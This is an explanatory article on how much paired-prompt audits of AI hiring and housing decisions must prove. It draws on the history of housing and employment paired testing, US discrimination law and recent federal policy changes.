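# What Evidentiary Standard Should Paired-Prompt Audits of AI Discrimination Meet?

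## Paired tests, paired prompts and standards of proof

A paired-prompt audit tests an AI language model for discrimination. The auditor gives the model two requests that are identical except for a sign of race, sex or another legally protected trait, and compares the answers. The method copies paired testing, in which housing and employment investigators send out people in pairs. Courts have long experience with paired tests, but it is still an open question how much a paired-prompt audit must show before a court or regulator relies on it.

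In an invented housing case, a landlord advertises a two-bedroom apartment. One morning a Black woman visits the rental office, says she earns $72,000 a year and has no pets, and asks to move in on the first of the month. The agent tells her the apartment is taken. That afternoon a white woman of about the same age gives the same agent the same salary, household and move-in date, and the agent offers to show her the apartment. Both women are testers, people who pose as home seekers or job applicants to record how a provider or employer treats them. They form a matched pair, alike in everything relevant except the trait under study. Investigators would call the pair discordant because the two women got different outcomes.

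In the prompt version, also invented, an auditor asks a language model to score a résumé from 0 to 100 for an accounting job. The name at the top is Greg Baker, and the model returns 82. The auditor changes only the name, to Jalen Washington, and the model returns 76. The name is the cue, the detail that signals the trait. If the employer interviews only people who score 80 or more, the résumé gets an interview under the first name but not under the second.

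Both results could have innocent explanations. Another renter may have backed out of the apartment between the two inquiries. The model may give 82 on one run and 76 on the next even when the name stays the same, because many systems choose their words partly at random. Auditors use the term "noise floor" for the rate at which a model changes its answer to an unchanged prompt.

Paired testing moved from housing to AI prompts through the correspondence test. In a correspondence test, the investigator sends a letter, e-mail or résumé instead of a tester, and a name or other written sign conveys the trait being tested. The best-known example is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, which put names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal on job applications. A paired-prompt audit keeps the written application but replaces the employer who reads it with a model.

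Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran an early large audit of this kind in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They tested Claude 2.0, a long-superseded model from Anthropic, where they worked. They had a language model draft questions on 96 kinds of decision and kept 70, from issuing a visa to making a job offer. Each question described one person in a paragraph and was worded so that "yes" was the good outcome for that person. Filling in nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups gave 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts. In a second set, the researchers replaced the stated race and gender with a name that suggested them.

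They measured the probability p that the model assigned to "yes" and converted it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that differences near 0 or 100 percent would not disappear. A group's discrimination score is essentially the gap in log odds between that group and a baseline, a white man aged 60. Zero means no difference. A score of +1 means that if the baseline's chance of a "yes" is 50 percent, the group's is 73 percent.

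Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and non-white people over the baseline, and disfavored people over 60. The racial effects shrank when only a name indicated race, and for Black-associated names the difference was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in six other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Emotional wording enlarged them, and a formal bulleted list reduced them. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or that it should ignore the demographic details, lowered the average score to about 0.15, while the answers still correlated at about 92 percent with the originals.

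This proves very little against any particular employer, and the researchers did not present it as evidence against one. They described the study of decisions in real applications as the gold standard and their own hypothetical questions as a complement to it. They used short descriptions of people instead of the résumés an employer would have, and they did not study what a human manager would do with the model's answer. The more lasting lesson about method is that the size of the disparity depended on the cue and the wording, and that a short added instruction removed most of it. An auditor who tests a bare model could therefore badly misjudge a product whose maker has added such an instruction.

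### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim, and a matched pair bears mainly on one of them.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal employment discrimination statute, forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court has read "because of" in terms of but-for causation, which means that the employer would have acted differently had the trait been different. A paired test checks for this by experiment. The investigator changes only the trait and sees whether the outcome changes.

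Disparate impact means a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer in that case required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991. Under the current law, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. In 2015 the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

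A matched-pair test can detect very little disparate impact because it equalizes the characteristics that produce it. Suppose a résumé scorer deducts ten points for any employment gap, and women in the applicant pool have more gaps than men. An auditor who submits the same résumé with a gap as Greg and as Emily will see the same deduction twice, even though the rule lowers women's scores more on average. Two testers with identical salaries would likewise fail to detect the effect of a landlord's minimum-income rule. Detecting this kind of harm requires data on the people who actually apply.

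The separation is not complete. An employer might buy a scorer in good faith and never learn that it gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. A plaintiff could then describe its use as a neutral practice with a disparate impact. Prompt pairs would help show that the scorer, rather than some difference among the applicants, caused that disparity.

Prompt pairs also leave more to prove in a disparate treatment case than testers do. A rental agent who lies to a tester about an apartment works for the landlord, and the lie is itself the unequal treatment. A gap between the scores for Greg Baker and Jalen Washington shows, at most, that the model's output depends on the name. Someone still has to show that an employer used the model in the way it was tested and acted on the score.

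Disparate-treatment law protects everyone alike. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lower courts may not place an extra burden on majority-group plaintiffs under Title VII. If the pattern that Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 had appeared in an employer's real hiring system, it would have supported claims by white men and, under a separate federal statute, by older applicants.

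### Three questions in one phrase

People who ask what "evidentiary standard" an audit should meet may have any of three questions in mind.

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the court will consider it at all. For expert testimony, the judge also applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides the weight of admitted evidence, meaning how much it proves. The standard of proof is how sure the jury or judge must be before the claim succeeds. In most civil cases, including discrimination cases, the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not.

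The standard of proof applies to the claim as a whole, and no single exhibit has to reach it. Invented numbers make this easier to see, though courts do not calculate this way. Say that a judge starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the scorer marks down Black applicants, which is odds of 1 to 4. Say too that a gap like the one between 82 and 76 would turn up in 60 percent of tests on a scorer that does this and in 30 percent of tests on a scorer that does not. The result is twice as likely if the claim is true, so it doubles the odds:

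(1/4) × (60/30) = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of about 33 percent, so the claim still fails even though the pair has raised the judge's estimate. Suppose there is also independent evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, such as a memo in which the vendor's engineers describe the same pattern. The odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent, and the claim succeeds, although neither the pair nor the memo would have been enough alone.

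Mixing up the three questions leads to bad arguments on both sides. A defendant may argue that the pair should be excluded because "one pair proves nothing," though that objection concerns its weight. A plaintiff may treat a ruling that an audit is admissible as if the judge had found it convincing. The weight of the pair depends partly on the 30 percent in the example, which an auditor can measure by running the same prompt repeatedly. Without that figure, a judge can only guess how much weight the pair deserves.

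A regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry does not need proof by a preponderance of the evidence, and courtroom rules of admissibility do not limit what it may read. It still has to judge how much weight the evidence deserves.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement, which changes what paired tests are needed for. Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability in every field as far as possible. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped the theory in their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability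 from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, as Claims Journal reported in *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

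The fullest legal argument for the retreat came on June 9, 2026. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), told the EEOC that its guidelines on the subject were unconstitutional. Its reasoning was that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions by race in order to stay out of court. The office did not reject impact claims outright. It would keep them as a means to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, within three limits:

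- An employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and selection methods such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job related from the start.
- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explained in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reads it as binding only the EEOC, which requested it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, nonetheless cited the opinion when it removed the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its regulations. Those guidelines, which four agencies adopted in 1978,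 set out how employers can justify a hiring test that has an adverse impact. The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its own interpretive portions of the guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Housing is following the same course more slowly. On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and leave the subject to the courts. That proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) issued a supplemental notice proposing to remove disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules as well, and reopened public comment on that addition for 60 days. Even a final rule would leave the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in place, so home seekers could still bring disparate-impact claims.

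Matched-pair evidence is as admissible as it was in 2024 and proves as much, but more cases now depend on that kind of proof. A federal agency that has given up disparate-impact claims can bring only disparate-treatment claims, and hiring statistics will rarely prove one without some further sign of intent. Bloomberg Government describes this as a higher bar for the EEOC. Matched pairs are one of the few ways to meet it without a confession or an incriminating email.

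Prompt pairs would help even in a disparate-impact case under the terms the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. A plaintiff who must tie the disparity to one specific practice can use them to single out the scorer. An employer who must show only a rational business purpose can usually do so for a scorer that rewards experience, but will struggle to name a purpose for deducting six points from Jalen Washington's score. If the plaintiff proves intentional discrimination, Title VII expressly rules out business necessity as a defense.

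The federal position now depends on intent, and a prompt pair is evidence only that an output depends on a cue. The Supreme Court has accepted that unequal results can be some evidence of motive, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the reason the defendant gives. An employer who had never heard of the problem has a fairly good reason to give, but one who kept using the scorer after seeing the audit has a much worse one.

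The June opinion leaves private suits and state-law claims over disparate impact in place, according to *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026). On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will enforce them in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), an advocacy group. An employer that uses a résumé scorer can therefore face a federal agency that looks only at disparate treatment and a state agency that also looks at disparate impact. A paired-prompt audit will provide much better evidence about treatment than about impact.

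There are four positions on what a paired-prompt audit should have to show. The first is that a court should weigh a documented pair as it weighs any witness's account. The second is that audits must satisfy the rules for scientific evidence. A third group would rely only on tests of the deployed system, meaning the model together with the instructions, data, settings and human steps an organization uses with it. A fourth would raise the standard as the proceeding advances. The disagreement is over three questions: whether changing a name isolates race or sex, how large a difference must be to count, and whether the form of the question produces the result.

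## How housing and employment testers build a matched pair

Testing programs try to find and remove every difference between the two testers besides race, because a landlord accused on the basis of a paired test will look for such differences. Scholars and community groups began developing this method for housing in the 1950s. HUD has since paid for four national studies, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012, and their protocols are the most detailed public account of the method. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes the sequence of steps, and *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) gives the 2000 protocol in detail, including the number of hours between visits.

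### Choosing and training the testers

Differences between the testers are the first confound, meaning something other than race that could explain the result. An agent may prefer the younger visitor or the more talkative one. Coordinators therefore pair people of the same sex and similar age. Aranda and Sewell (2015) report in *Fair Housing Testing* that coordinators also match temperament, pairing outgoing testers together and reserved testers together. Both worked at the Urban Institute, which ran HUD's last three national studies. Its interviewers turned away applicants who worked in the housing industry or had immediate family who did, and applicants who doubted their own objectivity. Recent studies also cap the number of tests one person can do, so that a single tester's manner cannot dominate the findings.

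Coordinators cannot assign race at random, so matched testers may still differ in other ways. Oh and Yinger accept that an unmatched trait could bias the results in either direction, though they think good management makes this unlikely. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman considered it a more serious danger. For the 2000 study, HUD's researchers recorded testers' actual income, education and work history. Taking those traits into account changed the results very little, which suggests that they were not a major source of bias, but traits nobody recorded could still have affected the results.

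Training is meant to make the two testers behave alike. Ross cites research showing that a home buyer's opening request strongly influences how the agent responds, so two testers who open differently are in effect running different tests. At the Urban Institute, testers attended a five- to six-hour session with role-playing, film clips and quizzes. Each then completed a practice test, from the first briefing to the final debriefing. Some quit at that point because they found they disliked posing as someone else.

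Programs disagree about how much to tell testers. In a blind audit, testers know only that they are helping with a study of how agents market housing. They do not know that they have a partner or that the subject is discrimination. This controls for testers' expectations, since a tester who is looking for prejudice may act warily or record ordinary brusqueness as a slight.

HUD's 1989 and 2000 studies told testers the purpose. Managers trained testers of different races together so that everyone received the same instruction, which meant that testers could see who else was in the room. Oh and Yinger say that testers who weren't told the purpose would have formed their own theories about the study. Telling them also made it possible to prepare them for bad treatment. In 1989 one agent watched a Black tester get out of a car, visibly reacted and drove off. Many testers came back from visits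 upset and angry, and the 2000 training prepared them for such treatment so that they would not overreact and invalidate the test. Because testers knew the purpose, the studies had to rely more on the report forms to limit bias.

### From the advertisement to the debriefing

If investigators chose which landlords to test, they would tend to pick ones they already suspected, and the results would not represent the whole market. In the 2000 study, the Urban Institute received the real estate sections of Sunday newspapers from every test city. Staff drew a random sample within a couple of hours, shuffled it and released the advertisements to local testing groups one at a time. For the thickest sections, they used a grid laid over the pages to select about one advertisement in 24. They located each advertisement by a single point, the upper corner of its first letter, so that a large advertisement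 was no more likely to be selected than a small one.

The advertisement also standardizes the opening request. In 1977 testers asked about a general type of housing. From 1989 on, both members of a pair asked about the same advertised unit, a change that *Housing Discrimination Study* (Turner, Struyk and Yinger, 1991) calls "anchoring." The unit came from the latest Sunday paper, so it was less likely to have been rented or sold before either tester arrived. In 2000 a white caller phoned ahead about every rental to confirm that it was available and check its price, size and location.

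Next, the coordinator invents a household for each tester, which controls for ability to pay and suitability for the unit. The coordinator bases income on the rent or sale price, chooses an occupation that fits the income, and bases family size on the size of the unit. The 2000 protocol ruled out certain jobs, such as law enforcement, because landlords might give people in those jobs special treatment.

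The two testers' incomes usually differ slightly. In enforcement tests, the tester from the disadvantaged group typically gets slightly better qualifications, and in HUD's national studies that tester always had a slightly higher income. In the invented rental case both women earned $72,000, but a real coordinator might have given the Black tester $74,000 so that the landlord could not explain the refusal by saying that the other applicant earned more. A landlord who cares about income should also lean toward the Black tester, so any error from the income difference should understate discrimination rather than exaggerate it. However, the higher income may offset a small amount of real discrimination and hide it.

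Oh and Yinger note that a research study could avoid bias by assigning incomes at random, because chance advantages cancel out over thousands of pairs. The margin matters more in a lawsuit that rests on one or two pairs, which are too few for those advantages to cancel out. HUD points out that in most markets minority testers are assigned higher incomes than actual minority home seekers have, and that the 2012 study's researchers thought this could lead them to understate discrimination.

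The order of visits also matters, because the second tester is at a disadvantage if the home is rented or sold between visits. In 1977, Black testers always went first in rental tests and white testers in sales tests. Homes taken between visits would have made discrimination look smaller than it was in rentals and larger than it was in sales. The later studies randomized the order, which spreads these losses evenly across both groups.

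| HUD study | Paired tests | Metropolitan areas | Groups compared with white testers | Opening request | Who went first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3,264 | 40 | Black | A type of housing | Black tester in rentals, white tester in sales |
| 1989 | 3,800 | 25 | Black, Hispanic | A unit from the latest Sunday newspaper | Random |
| 2000 | 4,600 | 23 | Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American | A unit from Sunday newspapers, with some local sources added | Random |
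| 2012 | 8,047 | 28 | Black, Hispanic, Asian | A unit from online listings | Random |

Randomizing the order of visits does not remove the effect of order within an individual pair, so coordinators also keep the gap between visits short. In 2000, rental visits were to take place 1 to 6 hours apart and sales visits 24 to 96 hours apart. A shorter gap leaves less time for the unit to be rented or sold between visits, but two very similar inquiries in quick succession may make an agent suspicious. The testers have no contact with each other during the test. They ask to see as many units as possible and state no preferences beyond the advertised unit and others like it, so that any narrowing of the choice comes from the agent.

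In its 2000 study, HUD sent some teams of three testers, two of them of the same race, to measure the random variation that remained after matching. Race cannot explain why an agent treats two white testers differently, so the difference between them shows how much treatment varies from visit to visit, which corresponds to a model's noise floor.

After the visit, each tester fills in a standardized form alone, using notes taken on site. The 2000 protocol required testers to do this within an hour. The deadline limits forgetting, and working alone keeps one tester's account from influencing the other's. Closed questions, such as how many units the agent showed, let a tester's expectations affect the answers less than a question about whether the agent was fair. The 2000 study also required a written narrative for a small random share of tests, as a check on the file. Testers learned which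 tests were selected only afterward, so they could not take extra care with them.

Finally, the test coordinator goes through the forms with each tester. This debriefing catches recording errors and departures from the script, which could otherwise be mistaken for differences in the agent's conduct. Aranda and Sewell found that errors were most common on a tester's first few tests. Someone other than the testers then compares the two accounts.

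A housing test normally ends before anyone applies for the unit. HUD notes that testers cannot legally give false information in a rental or loan application, so a tester with an invented job and income has to stop before the final decision.

### HUD's rules for the testers it funds

HUD pays private nonprofit groups to test through its Fair Housing Initiatives Program. The rules for their testers are in section 125.107 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Housing Initiatives Program* (1995), usually cited as 24 CFR 125.107. Testers must have training or experience in testing procedures. In addition, neither the testers nor the organization and its staff may:

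- have an economic interest in the outcome of the test, although they keep the right to recover damages for an injury of their own;
- be a relative of any party in the case;
- have worked for the tested person or firm, or had any other affiliation with it, within the past year;
- be a licensed competitor of the tested person or firm in listing, renting, selling or financing real estate.

State and local agencies that test with HUD money have to observe a five-year gap instead of one year.

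These rules address bias in the people who gather the evidence, but not how closely to match a pair, how many pairs to run, who should go first or how to record the visit. HUD once gave more guidance on test design. When the program began as a demonstration in the late 1980s, Congress required guidelines to ensure "credible and objective evidence," and HUD wrote detailed ones. They allowed funded tests only in response to a genuine allegation of discrimination. Congress did not keep the requirement for guidelines when it made the program permanent in 1992, and HUD dropped most of them in 1995. Since then, testing groups and the courts that hear their cases have decided how tests should be designed.

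One of the surviving restrictions barred testers with felony convictions or convictions for fraud or perjury. HUD's *Expanding the Fair Housing Testing Pool for FHIP and FHAP Funded Entities* (2024) removed it, effective May 3, 2024. HUD had never explained the ban but presumed it was meant to protect testers' credibility, because Rule 609 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets lawyers use certain convictions to attack a witness's truthfulness. HUD considered the ban broader than that rule and largely unnecessary. Testing groups often make audio or video recordings, which are then frequently more important than the tester's testimony.

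HUD also had a practical reason. Many landlords now screen applicants for criminal records, and a landlord may reject Black applicants for a record while accepting white applicants with a similar one. Only a tester with a real record can submit an application to find out whether this happens.

Funding for these tests is in dispute. According to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Al Green, 2026), HUD published funding notices in July 2026 that would have cut off local fair housing groups, and a federal court blocked the change in August.

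### Hiring tests in person

Employers are harder to test than landlords. A rental agent typically asks about only a few traits, and a coordinator can match the testers on all of them. In an interview, an employer also judges how likable or quick-witted each tester seems, which a script can't fully control.

In 1989 the Urban Institute sent pairs of young men, one Hispanic and one white, to apply for entry-level jobs in Chicago and San Diego, with about 150 pairs in each city. A year later it sent Black and white pairs to employers in Chicago and Washington, with about 200 or more in each city. As in the housing studies, researchers drew the openings at random from newspaper advertisements. The testers in each pair presented equivalent qualifications, and researchers recorded whether each man could apply, whether he got an interview and whether he got an offer.

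When both men were able to apply, employers interviewed only the white tester in 22 percent of the Hispanic-white pairs and 9 percent of the Black-white pairs, according to Ross. Subtracting the pairs in which only the minority tester got an interview leaves gaps of 14 and 6 percentage points. The Los Angeles Times' *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias* reports that in the Black-white study, which covered 476 jobs, 15 percent of white applicants received offers, three times the rate for Black applicants.

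The gap in offers was about 10 percentage points, compared with 6 points in interviews. Employers may have discriminated more once they had met the applicants. But the interview is also where the testers' own personalities could most affect the result, and we cannot tell these explanations apart from the numbers alone. Ross describes the evidence on whether testers' traits influenced the employment results as mixed. He reports that the evidence for housing tests does not support that worry.

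Government agencies have made little use of hiring tests, though the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, argues that federal, state and local agencies could run them fairly cheaply in almost every industry.

### Hiring tests on paper

In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided the personality problem by using invented résumés instead of testers. In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 résumés. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. At each quality level, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively white name to one résumé and a distinctively Black name to the other. They then counted the employers who telephoned or e-mailed to invite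 the applicant for an interview.

Résumés with white names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, or about one for every 10 sent. The rate for résumés with Black names was 6.45 percent, or about one for every 15. Better credentials increased callbacks considerably more for résumés with white names than for those with Black names.

The main advantage of a written test is that researchers can randomly assign a name, such as Emily or Lakisha, to the same résumé. They can't reassign an in-person tester's race, and each tester also brings a particular face, voice and history to every visit. Over enough applications, random assignment balances everything except the name between the groups. Employers may still be reacting to more than race, because names can signal other things too.

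Written tests do not even need pairs. A researcher can send each landlord or employer a single message with a randomly chosen name and compare the averages. Oh and Yinger point out that this lowers the risk of detection, because nobody receives two similar inquiries. It also makes the estimate noisier. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome and ρ the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair, which is high when both depend on the same landlord and the same apartment. With n inquiries from each group, the variance of the estimated gap is

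paired: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n  unpaired: 2σ²/n

If ρ is 0.75, an unpaired study needs four times as many inquiries for the same precision, which is often feasible when each inquiry is an e-mail. But an unpaired study lacks the comparison of two equally qualified people approaching the same landlord, which Oh and Yinger credit with making paired tests persuasive in court.

Low cost has also allowed researchers to study individual employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points on average. The gap varied widely among companies, and the fifth that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. An average over a whole labor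 market is weak evidence against any one employer, so results from hundreds of applications to the same company are much more relevant to a lawsuit against it.

A written test misses everything after the first reply. In HUD's 2012 rental tests, Black and white testers were almost equally likely to get an appointment, but agents told the white tester in a pair about more units significantly more often than they told the Black tester about more. An e-mail study that stopped at the appointment would have found almost no difference. Résumé studies likewise end at the callback, before the interview and the offer. Like a written test, a paired-prompt audit lets the auditor control every word of the input, but it usually captures only one early step in a longer decision.

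### Research tests and enforcement tests

The national studies and the tests that fair housing groups bring to court use the same method for different purposes. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, explain that researchers want to know how common discrimination is, so they need a representative sample and have to treat every landlord identically. Enforcement testers want to document what one landlord did, so they can adapt the test to the facts of the case and don't need to choose typical targets.

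The two kinds of test also differ in how their results are used. The research pairs, the most carefully standardized in the field, were not meant to prove that a particular landlord broke the law. In recent HUD studies, testers could not see the results of their own tests or sue over them. The researchers gave HUD the individual files under a contract that barred it from using information about specific landlords as evidence in litigation, though it could use the files to choose targets for further testing. Turner, Struyk and Yinger had likewise warned that the 1989 audits were not designed to assemble evidence in individual cases.

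*Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) argues from cases in and around New York City that standardization can also miss discrimination. Freiberg worked at the Fair Housing Justice Center, which investigated the cases. In several rental cases, an agent told both the Black and the white tester that someone else had already applied for the only available apartment. A standard test would have ended there with a finding of equal treatment. The center sent the testers back, each with a tester of the same race posing as a spouse. After seeing that both members of the white couple were white, the agent said that the other application was no longer pending and that several apartments were available. The Black couples were still told that nothing was available.

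Other landlords would never have entered a research sample because they did not advertise. One, who controlled hundreds of apartments in a mostly white part of the Bronx, filled vacancies through referrals from white tenants. The manager told a white tester that "if you run ads, you get all kinds of things." At another building, the manager was friendlier to Black testers than to white ones but lied to the Black testers about vacancies, so a real applicant would have had little reason to complain.

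The longest of these investigations involved two Bronx housing cooperatives, where buyers needed written references from three existing shareholders. The center ran a single paired test, which lasted two months and included dozens of contacts between the two couples and a real estate agent. The test produced evidence that the requirement gave the white couple an advantage. After a lawsuit, a broker had to surrender her license and the cooperatives had to drop the requirement.

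An enforcement group selected these cases, so they show that such evasion happens but not how often. HUD's researchers looked for a related problem in 2000 by adding community newspapers, fliers and foreign-language papers to their samples. They found no evidence that discrimination varied by source, but this finding may not apply to landlords who do not advertise at all. Freiberg and Squires nonetheless make a strong case that equal treatment at first contact is poor evidence of equal treatment overall, and a standard paired test covers only part of the transaction.

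Enforcement testers can decide when to follow up, whom to send back and when to stop. Agents sometimes treat two people differently by chance, so an investigator who keeps testing the same landlord will probably find a discordant pair eventually, even if the landlord is fair. A judge who sees that pair needs to know how many others the investigator ran and what happened in them.

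## The case for weighing a documented pair like any witness's account

Lawyers who bring discrimination cases regard a tester as a witness to a conversation. They think the judge should ask whether her account is relevant, and the jury should decide whether to believe her and how much her account proves. The defendant's lawyer can question her under oath about how many other pairs she ran and what happened in them, which they consider the proper check on a weak test or a chance result.

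### The tester as an eyewitness

The fullest statement of this view is the Justice Department's *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in a Missouri housing case in 2000. A fair housing group and the city of Florissant had sued a real estate company, Gordon A. Gundaker, alleging on the basis of paired tests that its agents steered buyers toward different neighborhoods by race. The company wanted to exclude the tests as badly designed, and the plaintiffs' experts under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court required judges to check that expert testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The judge scheduled a hearing on whether the tests themselves had to pass that check, and noted that there was little law to follow.

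The department argued that *Daubert* does not apply to testers. Judges screen experts because experts, unlike other witnesses, may give opinions about things they never saw. A tester describes a conversation she took part in. The department compared her to an undercover officer or an informant, and warned that holding testers to a scientific standard would affect law enforcement far beyond housing.

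On this view, the design of a test still matters, but the jury judges it. The company complained that the group had not used a recognized method, such as the one in an earlier Ohio steering case. The department replied that the Ohio court had not required any method, and that the company could raise every flaw in cross-examination. A judge could still exclude a test under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence. The department thought only "an extreme case" would qualify. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *Metro. St. Louis Equal Hous. Opportunity Council v. Gordon A. Gundaker* (2001), agreed that the testers' own accounts were factual evidence for a jury.

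The department also argued that jurors can compare two visits without an expert's help. It quoted *Davis v. Mansards* (1984), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, where the landlord's lawyers had pointed to every difference between the Black applicants and the white ones. One woman's husband was absent, another applicant needed a ground-floor apartment, and another had gone to the wrong rental office. The judge found that these differences did not explain the unequal treatment.

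The Justice Department had an interest in the answer because by then it had filed 60 cases based on its own tests. It conceded in a footnote that when social scientists use test results to estimate how common discrimination is in a city, their conclusions are opinion and have to meet the rules for experts. A tester can therefore tell the jury that an agent said nothing was available, but an estimate that the agent turns away a third of all Black callers would have to meet those rules.

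### What enforcement groups need from a test

Enforcement groups plan their tests with this kind of testimony in mind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *Village of Bellwood v. Dwayne Realty* (1979), described how coordinators prepare testers to draw out practices "about which the tester can later testify." A usable test meets three conditions:

- The law covers the defendant. Title VII applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, for instance, so a flawless pair cannot support a Title VII claim against a smaller one.
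- The group has preserved its records, and the tester is able to testify. The EEOC, in its *Enforcement Guidance* (1996) on testers, instructs its staff to collect sworn statements from both members of the pair, any notes they made during the test or immediately afterward, and the sponsoring group's debriefing documents.
- The evidence is aimed at a specific violation. In an enforcement test, as Freiberg and Squires explain, the investigator compares a landlord's conduct against what the law requires.

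None of these conditions requires a random sample or a minimum number of pairs, and an unpaired test can sometimes meet them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Fair Housing Enforcement Organizations Use Testing To Expose Discrimination* (2014) describes how a group in Spokane, Washington, made 47 test calls to companies that offered to rescue homeowners from foreclosure. The group checked what each company told a single caller against federal and state lending rules. It reported 14 companies to the state, which took enforcement action.

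When a pair is necessary, enforcement agencies worry about chance. The EEOC suggests sending several pairs to the same employer to make sure the difference was not a "fluke," an oversight or a clash of personalities. It also suggests a follow-up call to confirm that the job was still open after the employer told the Black applicant it had been filled. These steps can make the evidence more persuasive, but the agency does not require them before accepting a charge.

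The EEOC also gives its investigators an example of how to weigh an employer's explanation. If the employer says the white tester seemed more ambitious, the investigator should find out whether the coordinator matched the two testers' demeanor and whether the interviewer's notes mention ambition. Other applicants' files will show whether the employer normally cares about ambition or holds minority applicants to a different standard. A lawyer would test any witness's story against the documents in much the same way.

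### Why courts accept the deception

Testers lie about who they are and what they want, so a defendant can argue that they are unreliable witnesses. The standard answer is the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Richardson v. Howard* (1983). In June 1978 two Black sisters, Cynthia and Gale Richardson, went to see a two-bedroom apartment in an 84-unit complex in Chicago Ridge, Illinois. The manager told them that the last one had just been rented. Cynthia Richardson testified that she telephoned as soon as she got home, without giving her name, and that the manager now had at least two available.

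Five days later Richardson went back with Joan Elbert, a white investigator from a fair housing organization. The manager showed Elbert one apartment and mentioned another. About half an hour later, Richardson went in and the manager told her nothing was available. At trial the manager said Elbert had asked her to hold the apartment, which would have explained the answer to Richardson. Elbert denied it. The trial judge ruled for the landlord, discounting Elbert's testimony because she was a "professional tester" who admitted giving the manager false information.

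The appeals court ordered a new trial. It found the deception regrettable but "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination." It added that a tester's evidence may deserve more weight than an ordinary witness's, because testers are more likely to be careful and dispassionate than people who think a landlord has just discriminated against them. The court also said that testers help innocent landlords by quickly disproving false accusations.

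The point about dispassion is debatable, because Elbert worked for an organization that investigates housing discrimination and a jury could reasonably take that into account. The court held only that a judge may not disbelieve a tester simply because she is one, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend. It left the question of whether the landlord had discriminated for the new trial.

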